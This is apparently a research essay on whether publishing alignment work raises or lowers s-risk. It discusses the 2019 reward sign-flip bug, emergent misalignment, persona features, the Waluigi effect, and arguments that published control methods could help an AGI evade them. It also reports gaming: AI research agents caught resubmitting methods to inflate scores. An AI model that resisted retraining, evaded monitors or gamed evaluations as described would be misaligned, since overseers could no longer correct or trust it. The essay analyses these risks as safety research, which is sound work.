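### Whether other work can make up for the harm

In 2023, Gloor proposed combining alignment work with direct measures against s-risk, so that it matters less whether alignment work raises or lowers the risk. He expected extra alignment work to have a smaller net effect than the direct measures, partly because the direction of its effect is so uncertain. The direct measures include designing AIs that are far from any hyperexistential catastrophe and preventing them from acquiring malevolent motives.

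Inferring that a paper's overall effect is small because it could be good or bad works better with a single best guess than with a range. Someone who thinks gains and losses are about equally likely will expect a net effect near zero, but a person who can only say that the effect lies between −4 and 3 can't draw that conclusion.

DiGiovanni is more doubtful about alignment in his guide to s-risks. He grants that it could prevent some of the suffering an uncontrolled AI might cause, but thinks it is unlikely to be "robustly positive for reducing s-risks", given near misses, malevolent control and the possibility that an aligned AI spreads sentient life without preventing its suffering. Targeted work, such as research on cooperation between AIs, has fewer ways to backfire if it changes only a few well-understood factors. But he doesn't claim that targeted work is always better, since broader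 efforts, such as promoting norms against risking immense suffering, depend less on any one model of the future being right. His later work on unawareness makes it harder to be confident in either approach.

Gloor and DiGiovanni agree that direct measures are the better way to reduce s-risk. Gloor's portfolio mainly shows how people with different priorities can work together. Suppose a community's alignment work has an effect between −4 and 3, where positive numbers mean less s-risk, and its targeted work has an effect between 5 and 8. The combined effect is between 1 and 11, so the community reduces s-risk even if its alignment work increases it. But compared with doing the targeted work alone, adding alignment work could still make the result worse by up to 4 or better by up to 3. The reason to include it must therefore be its other benefits, such as preventing extinction.

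This limits how much a portfolio can help a single paper's author. Targeted work that other people will do anyway makes publishing the paper better only if it changes the paper's own effects. For example, if developers reliably tested for reversed goals before using any value-learning method, the greatest harm from the original paper might fall from 5 units to 0.5. The paper's net effect would then lie between 0.5 and 3, and the author could publish it without edits. Developers would have to be using the test already, because a proposed test wouldn't reduce the harm.

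St. Jules suggested judging the whole collection of safety work by whether it increases any risk without definitely making up for it elsewhere. A funder can respond by paying for a missing safeguard, but most authors can change only their own papers. For them, the more useful part of Gloor's argument is the cooperative norm that people should avoid doing great harm to what others value if they can do so with a reasonable sacrifice. In the worked example, editing gives up about 0.2 to 0.5 units of benefit and removes up to 4.5 units of harm, so even an author who thinks the worst outcomes are unlikely has a reason to publish the edited version.

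## Evidence on whether AI systems land near human values and can be turned against them

Byrnes and St. Jules disagreed about two matters of fact. Byrnes expected developers to build systems with goals somewhere near human ones even without specialist safety research. St. Jules doubted that moving a system's goals closer to human ones would keep making it safer, because a nearly aligned system might be easier to turn into something terrible, or might do more harm once it turned. Researchers have evidence on both points, but most of it comes from language models answering questions, and these models may work quite differently from the AGI Byrnes has in mind.

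### The sign error of 2019

The closest real case to Tomasik's SignFlip is the sign error at OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a language model to continue texts in a positive tone, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from natural language. If r is the predicted human rating, K measures the drift and β sets the weight of the penalty, training was supposed to maximise

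r − βK.

A change to the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Training therefore maximised −r − βK, which kept the text fluent while pushing its rating as low as possible. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues, who called the result "maximally bad output", were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a run, as any worker can stop a Toyota assembly line by pulling a cord.

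The incident weakens one reassuring argument about sign errors, that a system with a reversed objective would learn nothing. That may be true of a system trained from scratch, but this model could already write, and the error trained it to use that skill for the reversed objective.

The stakes were low, since the model could only produce text and its makers could throw it away. It produced explicit text because the raters' instructions ranked such text lowest, and it had no special tendency towards suffering. The ranking accidentally worked a little like the decoy that Yudkowsky considered, a harmless event ranked below everything else. The case fits his view that the danger of a sign flip depends on what a system's goal ranks as worst.

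### Where systems end up by default

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text (pretraining). Developers then use example answers and ratings to turn it into an assistant (post-training). To predict human writing well, a model has to predict what cruel, kind and miserable people write, so it has some representation of suffering and cruelty before anyone tries to align it.

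Pretrained models also behave somewhat like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that models across families and sizes match human behaviour better before post-training than after. But a model can match human behaviour without being close to human values, because people are sometimes cruel and a model that imitates them accurately will sometimes be cruel too.

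In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how training text affects a model's default behaviour. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only what the text said about AI. They then asked each model to choose, as an AI assistant in various situations, between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training. The second set of questions covered situations for which the researchers had written no training documents.

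| Training text | First set of questions | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Each question had two answers, so a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned one 50% of the time, and the 45% for ordinary text shows little default in either direction. The added stories made up only about 1% of the text, yet the positive ones changed behaviour a great deal. Some of this effect lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with positive stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

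These results also matter for publication decisions, because safety papers about misbehaving AIs can end up in training text. The harm looks small, though. Adding millions of documents about misaligned AIs raised the first score by six points and left the second unchanged. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one.

AI models trained as assistants lean towards humane values. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports that, when nobody steered them, all the models it tested favoured universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) over power. For two of them, this preference was small compared with the variation between scenarios. Developers had already trained these models as assistants, so we can't tell from their preferences what would have happened without alignment work.

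It's also hard to decide which alignment work counts as specialist safety research. Ziegler and colleagues thought that learning from human ratings mattered for both capability and safety. If companies would have adopted this method anyway to make their products useful, today's assistants support Byrnes's claim that obvious techniques get AI systems near human values, but if companies needed safety researchers to invent it, the assistants are evidence against his claim. We can't observe which is true, because there is no AI industry without a safety field to compare with ours.

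AI systems that learn mainly from human text now seem likely to represent human values at least partly, but whether they pursue those values is less settled. The evidence is also weaker for the brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects, which would get its goals from a reward function rather than from imitating people.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a narrow change in training could make a well-behaved assistant broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves and answers that called for human eradication.

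How often broad misalignment appeared depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions Betley and colleagues selected, but 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the same vulnerable code appeared as material for a security course. The broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself.

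In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that only rewarded wrong answers also caused the misalignment. A reward carries much less information than a written example, and the researchers suspect it was enough because the model already had some representation of broad misalignment.

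Later studies raise doubts about how general emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They concluded that larger models are more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues, who tested eight open models on 13 datasets, caution that reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned, so differences between studies may partly reflect how researchers measured the effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data.

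The control with the security course hasn't always worked either. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. The effect may be weak in models of that size. Domingues and colleagues instead trained their control models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no misalignment. The researchers also excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. Their results make it hard to dismiss the whole phenomenon as a side effect of fine-tuning.

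### Preventing and reversing it

Emergent misalignment has so far been fairly easy to undo. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to the original fault, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%. Rao and colleagues warn that much of the apparent speed of such recoveries disappears after controlling for response length.

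Developers can often avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They also describe inoculation prompting, which changes the training data to suppress the unwanted behaviour. It cut misalignment in one model from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

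A model that behaves well again after realignment may not be fully restored. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compares how models describe themselves before misaligned training, after it, and after realignment. Their self-descriptions changed sharply after the misaligned training, and realignment moved them most, but not all, of the way back.

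### Character traits inside a model

Representation engineering works because some character traits correspond to directions in the space of a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes work by Chen and colleagues on "persona vectors". A persona vector v is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. If h stands for the model's current activations, changing them to

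h + αv

strengthens the trait when α is positive and weakens it when α is negative. Developers can also monitor activations along v to notice a change in character.

Wang and colleagues used a related tool, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler components called features. The feature with the most influence over emergent misalignment responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some models that reasoned in writing before answering produced text that mentioned having a "bad boy" persona.

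Their explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them harmful. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes a harmful character more influential, because such a character would give that advice, and the model then also shows the rest of that character's behaviour.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. In one of them, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. The researchers then searched a million web documents for passages that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. Models may learn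 the misaligned persona from villains in human writing, but something about the form of the training examples makes them adopt it.

Other results suggest that the relevant structure exists before the harmful training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how it would behave afterward. Nadaf identified a small set of directions that represented reckless and cautious characters across four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though it also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. Adding them to the original model made it misaligned without fine-tuning.

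However, Nadaf's starting model had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the structure came from human writing or whether alignment training helped create it.

### The alignment paradox and the Waluigi effect

West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that aligning a model better with human values could make it easier to turn against them. A model has to distinguish good from bad in order to avoid what is bad, and alignment training might make that distinction more precise. Once training has separated good from bad, and both from the model's other knowledge, an adversary may be able to reverse the model's values without damaging its abilities. West and Aydin discuss attacks on a model's activations, prompts and outputs. Their paper is a perspective article with no experiments of its own.

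Tomasik argues that in SignFlip, a better-aligned AI causes more suffering if its goal is reversed. According to West and Aydin's paradox, better alignment may also make the reversal easier.

The Waluigi effect, an earlier conjecture from the forum LessWrong, is similar. Named after the villainous counterpart of the Nintendo character Luigi, it predicts that training a chatbot to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to bring out, because a description of the good character also specifies its opposite.

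*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves a formal version, treating a model as a weighted combination of characters. Suppose training gives the good character enough extra weight to move the model's behaviour by 3 units, but the behaviour as a whole can change by at most 1. The other characters must then offset at least 2 of those units, so at least one opposed character must gain influence. The proof depends on that limit. Alignment training usually aims to change behaviour, and if the behaviour can move by the full 3 units, no opposed character has to gain influence.

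Wang and colleagues came closest to testing the paradox directly. They fine-tuned a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests, on bad advice. If safety training made reversal easier, this version should have been harder to misalign than the ordinary one, but it became about as misaligned. In reinforcement learning experiments with another model, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned, so safety training gave some protection there. The test wasn't perfect, because even the helpful-only versions had learned to be useful assistants.

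Schreiber and Goldstein have the best evidence on the other side. Models that were better aligned at the start got worse during training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 that remained after controlling for model size. They caution that these models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. A high starting score can also drop further. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) reports a similar result for AI agents that play text-based games. Steering toward unethical behavior increased violations more in agents that had learned to behave ethically than in ordinary agents, which were already behaving badly.

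The results differ for attacks through prompts. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) reports that post-training made it harder to pressure a model into reversing its recommendation. In 59 of 60 conditions, a Claude model did not once in 50 attempts choose the option it had originally disfavoured. But *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports large differences between assistants, and instructions could move some of them a long way against values such as benevolence. Any general effect of alignment on how easily models can be reversed must be small enough for differences between developers' methods to hide it.

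The results of Tice and colleagues count against a strong version of the Waluigi effect. Their stories about well-behaved AIs also explained why the AI had rejected the bad option, so the training text described both good and bad behavior. The models still made far fewer misaligned choices. But the researchers measured default behavior, and a model could behave better by default while becoming easier for an adversary to reverse.

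West, Aydin and several co-authors later proposed a remedy in *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025). They would build values into the training text from the beginning, so that nobody could easily separate a model's values from its skills. They offer no experiments, and the evidence from others is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that early training had lasting effects, but Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that such effects could be fragile.

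Baines and colleagues trained some models on documents about trading-ship dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions that fitted both motives. When the motives later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the other motive reduced these figures to 13% and 46%.

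Later training could therefore overturn either motive, which suggests that the models' motives were shallow in general, not that good ones were especially easy to reverse. More of the earlier training didn't prevent this. This is still a risk for anyone who relies on alignment to last, since ordinary mistakes in later training could undo it.

### Harmful characters and stable goals

These experiments show that current models can represent harmful characters and act like them, but not that any model has a stable goal of creating suffering, which SignFlip requires.

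Most emergently misaligned models still answered the majority of questions acceptably. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and anti-human sentiment, and found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in different ways. The eight did not include a tendency to create suffering minds. Vetter and colleagues' strongest feature made a model propose cruel plans in the voice of a "harmful assistant", but the model sometimes added that the suggestions were hypothetical. This looks more like playing a villain than consistently trying to make the world worse.

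Harmful fine-tuning may not produce a consistently malicious character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that it also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, some of the bad behaviour comes from confusion, which would make the model less able to carry out a long plan.

However, what a model writes in a conversation is weak evidence about its goals. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, models that had switched to maximising profit still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A model could also talk like a villain but act harmlessly, or talk pleasantly but have a harmful aim. Researchers can learn more from how models act when given choices, especially over long tasks.

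The easy recoveries are only partly reassuring, because the models in these studies had no way to interfere with their retraining. A powerful AI that acted to preserve its goals might prevent anyone from correcting it, so the same kind of mistake could be much harder to undo.

### An experiment that could separate the two positions

The disagreement between Byrnes and St. Jules depends on how better alignment changes three quantities. Let D be the suffering one expects from a system that works as its developers trained it, F the suffering if its values are reversed, and p the probability of a reversal. Expected suffering is then

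(1 − p) × D + p × F.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a crude system has D = 10, F = 20 and p = 1%, for a total of 10.1. A better-aligned system might have D = 2 and F = 100. At the same p, its total is about 3, so it is safer even though a reversal would be five times as bad. But if better alignment also raised p to 10%, its total would be 11.8, and the crude system would be safer. Existing studies mostly measure how often models misbehave, which doesn't separate a change in p from a change in F.

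A useful experiment would start with models of equal size and skill that differed only in how much alignment training they had received. Each would act in a simulated world where it could help, harm, ignore or create characters. The characters wouldn't need to feel anything, because the experiment would measure only what the models did to them. Researchers would then expose every model to the same training errors and hostile pressures, and compare the results with those of a model indifferent to the characters.

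If Byrnes is right, even the least aligned models would show some concern for the characters, or a distorted version of it, and total harm would fall as alignment improved. St. Jules's worry would gain support if partly aligned models did more harm than the indifferent one, or if errors turned the best-aligned models into the most harmful. Researchers could start at little expense with the models that Tice and colleagues have released, since these differ only in their training text. They would also need to check, as Domingues and colleagues do, that a model had not simply become less capable.

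Such an experiment could estimate how much D and F change with alignment, and how easily a given error makes each model fail. It could not measure how often developers of a much more powerful system would make that error and miss it, so estimating p would still depend partly on judgement about the developers.

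## Evidence on how much a publication changes what gets built

A paper can raise or lower s-risk only if it changes what developers build or when they build it. If another group would have published the same method a month later, the paper does little additional harm or good. To estimate a paper's effect, an author has to compare what happens after publication with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so most of the evidence is indirect.

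Suppose a paper makes a method available t years before somebody else would have published it. Suppose also that in any given year there is a chance h that developers build the first system able to keep its goals fixed for a very long time. The probability that this happens while only the paper makes the method available is roughly

h × t.

If h is 10% and t is half a year, the result is 5%, so an author who had assumed that nobody else would ever find the method should reduce the estimated effect to a twentieth of its size. These numbers are invented. The formula also leaves out the possibilities that the paper changes h by bringing AGI closer and that the author's version of the method differs from the one other people would have published.

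Gloor points out that AI companies would try to align their systems even without outside researchers, which suggests that others would often soon find what a paper reports. Companies want their products to do as they are told, so they have a strong commercial reason to look for alignment methods. Withholding a paper on such a method would not prevent near misses, because the companies' own attempts could produce them. Companies have much less reason to study rare errors that would lead to astronomical suffering, so an outside paper on those errors might appear years before anyone else's.

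### Who gains when researchers disclose

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research increases its misuse and when it reduces it. Their examples come from the time of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Their framework doesn't depend on that model.

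Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have had it otherwise. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone differs for each part of a publication. A new insight helps experts who had nearly reached it, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

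The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people will look for a fix, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. These factors favor publishing software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw without help. The case for publishing flaws in physical locks is weaker. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system by hand.

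Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it exploits social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't simply stop recognising each other by voice. Detection offers only limited protection. When researchers used a detector to filter the output of Grover, a model that writes fake news, the articles that got past it were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples and did not measure how often this happens.

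Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon, and advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten groups each publish because they expect the other nine to, all ten publish, even if every group would have preferred that nobody did. The h × t calculation estimates what one author can change if everyone else's behaviour is fixed, so the field-wide question is the better guide when other groups are likely to follow the author's example or are reasoning in the same way.

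Authors can also underestimate a paper's effect by judging it alone. Some critics thought GPT-2 was useless for disinformation because its users couldn't easily control what it wrote, but researchers soon built models that took a title and other details as instructions. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend assessing the family of methods that a paper is likely to lead to. By this standard, a paper on learning which summaries readers prefer could count as an early step towards learning human values in general.

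### When the harm comes from a developer's mistake

The framework applies directly to misuse by cruel rulers and to AIs that make threats. In a near miss, however, the person who applies the research doesn't want the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss such cases briefly in an appendix, replacing the attacker with someone who is careless or gives the risk low priority. They mention the student behind the Morris worm, who meant to spread a harmless program across computer networks, but it was far more virulent than he expected.

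Disclosure looks better in this case, because a well-meaning developer would welcome a fix. Researchers can also correct the technology before or after publication without having to change society. If only a few companies can build the most capable systems, a fix such as a test for reversed signs has to reach only those companies, which makes it about as easy to spread as a software patch.

The comparison with patches fails if the mistake is found too late. Software companies can repair a product after an attack, but nobody may be able to repair an AI that has already taken control and protects its goals. Some mistakes also have no known fix. Developers can check for a wrong minus sign, but they have no agreed test of whether a system has understood happiness correctly. A published value-learning method could therefore spread much faster than any protection against its failures.

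The Goldilocks zone is also different for near misses. The leading companies are the most likely to build a decisive system and to discover a profitable method themselves. A paper on such a method might change little about what they build, though it could help weaker competitors catch up. A warning about a neglected failure could change more, because even the best engineers won't test for a problem they haven't thought of. This difference follows from what companies have reason to look for, but no study has measured it.

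### Whether human-feedback training sped up commercial AI

The most detailed dispute over whether a safety method sped up AI in general is about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), shortly after ChatGPT succeeded. He argued that the method mattered little to companies' income at the time, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well.

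One critic replied in the comments that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI, and he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback. He also argued that nobody else had been about to do the same. Between the two releases, Anthropic was the only other company working on AI capabilities that had built a comparable training system, and its staff overlapped substantially with the original group.

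Christiano thought ChatGPT had mostly revealed abilities that the public hadn't noticed, and that a later model would soon have revealed them anyway. He pointed to two OpenAI models, one trained on approved examples and the other with human feedback, that differed only modestly on similar tasks. Commenters noted that OpenAI might have changed other things between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

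Much of the disagreement between Christiano and the critic disappeared when they compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks. If human feedback accounted for at least half of that difference, the critic's estimate for the method was at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's estimate for the method would be well below one to four weeks, because he thought training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. These are all guesses, and nobody can rerun the event to check them.

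Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, then provided a rough natural experiment, if commenters were right to suspect that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without human-feedback training. Sydney behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable" and took this as evidence that human-feedback training had mattered a great deal. Another commenter argued that both sides could be partly right, because two models may score almost the same on ordinary tasks and still differ greatly when users try to provoke them.

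Another objection was that the research was neutral if others would have done it anyway and harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He conceded that most of the follow-up research that human feedback was meant to enable had not worked well on models as large as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop the method and worked on other approaches in the meantime.

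This dispute is mostly about the past, because human-feedback training is now one of several techniques. Tice and colleagues list constitutional AI and reinforcement learning with checkable answers among those now common at leading companies. How much a speed-up raises s-risk depends on what people would have done with the lost weeks. If nobody would have used them to study near misses or threats, losing them did little to raise s-risk.

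### Safety scores and general capability

Some measured progress in safety may not depend on safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this by calculating how closely models' ranks on each safety benchmark followed their ranks in general capability. They measured capability with a single score, the weighted combination of twelve capability benchmarks that varied most across models. For 26 chat models, this score explained about 71% of the variation in capability benchmark results.

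For MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, it was 62.1%. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and the researchers regarded anything under 40% as low. Scores on both alignment benchmarks also rose with the computing power used in training. The researchers warned that companies could present a larger model as progress in safety.

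These correlations are a reason to doubt the counterfactual benefit of a paper whose main result is a higher score on a benchmark that larger models do well on anyway. Developers might soon have reached the same score by training a larger model. The correlations are across models, so they don't show that publishing a safety method makes models more capable.

More recent experiments measure capability alongside safety, though they do not repeat the correlations on current models. Tice and colleagues found that adding stories of well-behaved AIs to the training text made models better behaved but lowered their average scores on seven capability tests by two to four percentage points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop safety methods and rejected any method that clearly reduced scores in knowledge,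 mathematics or following instructions. This check was designed to catch losses, so a method that made a model more capable would have passed.

Neither kind of test captures every spillover. A model that resists hidden instructions in a web page is a better product even if it hasn't improved at mathematics, and that attracts customers and investment.

### Whether safer products lead to riskier releases

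Safety research can also affect whether a company releases a system at all, which can create the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe. Suppose a company releases a system only if it estimates the chance of catastrophe at below 5%. Research that lowers the chance from 10% to 4% would lead to a release, and the risk to the world would rise from nearly zero to 4%. If the company would have released the system at 10% anyway, the same research would cut the risk by six percentage points.

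The effect of publishing also depends on whether everyday failures have the same causes as catastrophic ones. If they do, fixing a chatbot's insults and errors also makes a disaster less likely. Otherwise, researchers may remove the failures that would have made customers and managers cautious while leaving the worst ones in place. Theoretical work that no company would pay for adds more to total safety research than work on a product's visible faults, but it could also be the last advance needed to make a risky system seem ready.

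The Sydney episode is weak evidence on both sides. If the critic was right, human feedback made this kind of product sellable. But Microsoft released Sydney before anyone had fixed its behaviour, so obvious faults didn't keep it off the market. A paper on reversed signs is unlikely to affect a release in this way, because a company won't hold back a system over an error it has never considered. A paper that shows how to make powerful systems reliably obedient could have a much larger effect.

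### Papers as training text

A published paper can also affect AI systems even if no developer reads it, because language models learn from text on the internet. Models may learn how an AI is expected to behave from discussions of misbehaving AIs. Tice and colleagues list technical safety papers and fiction among the sources of such discussions. In their experiment, removing most discussion of AI from the training data reduced misaligned choices, and adding stories of misbehaving AIs increased them slightly on one set of questions.

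The filter removed far more than safety papers. It flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main training text, including general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. The improvement after filtering is therefore weak evidence about the effect of safety researchers' writing. The added documents were also unusually well targeted. The researchers generated an average of 2,780 documents for each of 2,671 test questions, all showing an AI in a similar situation making the bad choice. The documents took the form of news stories, lectures, research papers and science fiction.

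The model that became worse was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of added stories, and its rate of misaligned choices rose by six percentage points. A paper of 15,000 tokens is about one 370,000th the length of that added text. If the effect were proportional, one paper would raise the rate by less than 0.00002 of a percentage point. But the effect might not be proportional, and other people may quote and summarise an influential paper thousands of times. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of documents could be enough to influence even a very large model.

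The timing of the text in training also matters. The model given bad stories throughout training behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one, but the researchers found that bad stories added only near the end could leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices. Good stories also worked when added late. The final model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time when good stories appeared only in a short last stage, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout training. Developers worried about safety papers in the training text can therefore respond without asking anyone to stop writing them.

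Some papers might still be worth filtering out of training data. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model infer when someone is watching. For most other discussions, their results suggest it is better to show a model how an AI considers a bad action and rejects it. The evidence comes from small models, far from the systems that could cause an s-risk. None of the added documents was designed to test whether reading about astronomical suffering makes a model more likely to cause it.

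### Stenseke's arguments for silence

An AI could learn from safety research in its training text, and a capable system could also look up papers and use them against their authors. Stenseke (2025), in *Counter-productivity and suspicion*, gives two arguments for not talking about the AGI control problem, which is how people could control an AI much more intelligent than themselves.

The argument from counter-productivity is that a misaligned AGI could learn from published control methods how to defeat them. The argument from suspicion is that openly discussing how to control an AGI may make it more likely to see and treat humanity as a threat. Stenseke's *Don't talk about the AGI control problem*, a short summary of the paper, says that both arguments also apply to alignment research, though less directly.

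Stenseke finds the objections to his two arguments for silence unsuccessful, but after considering objections to a policy of silence itself, he finds it inconclusive whether anyone should adopt one. The arguments give researchers a reason to stay silent, which other reasons may outweigh.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suggests one reply to the first argument. An AGI capable of defeating humanity would probably gain little from most published ideas, because it could work them out itself. For example, it could infer that people might monitor it, restrict its access or try to switch it off, but it would find it harder to work out which monitor a particular company uses or what that monitor misses. The first argument is therefore a stronger reason to keep a safeguard's details private than to avoid the subject. It also applies more strongly to systems of middling ability, which could follow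 a published method of evasion but couldn't invent one.

Decades of public discussion about controlling AI weaken the argument from suspicion, because one more paper can hardly reveal that people are worried. An AGI could also learn this from how its developers treat it, so silence would remove only part of the evidence. And an AGI that discovered a secret plan to control it might be more alarmed than one that had read an open discussion, though how it would react in either case is speculation. But if the argument is right, it matters for s-risk as well as extinction, since an AI that regards people as enemies may be more willing to threaten or punish them.

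Secrecy also has a drawback, because outside scientists can't find the flaws in a control method that nobody may discuss. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* concerns the secret development of AGI and doesn't answer Stenseke, but it proposes a way to allow outside scrutiny while keeping the models out of terrorists' hands. The public would know what the latest systems can do, and outside scientists could do alignment research on them and criticise the developer's case for their safety.

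### Automated safety research

A paper also makes less difference if machines can produce similar ideas cheaply. Chen and colleagues built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each behaviour, four agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, searching the web, proposing methods, training the model for about 30 minutes at a time and sharing their results.

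The methods the agents found reduced all ten behaviours, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. A monitor checked their code, and the researchers excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which they detected cheating, such as resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

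For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for that long would cost roughly $130, excluding the cost of the computers that trained the models, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a human researcher's time.

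The contest favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues present the contest as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, machines find promising methods and people refine them.

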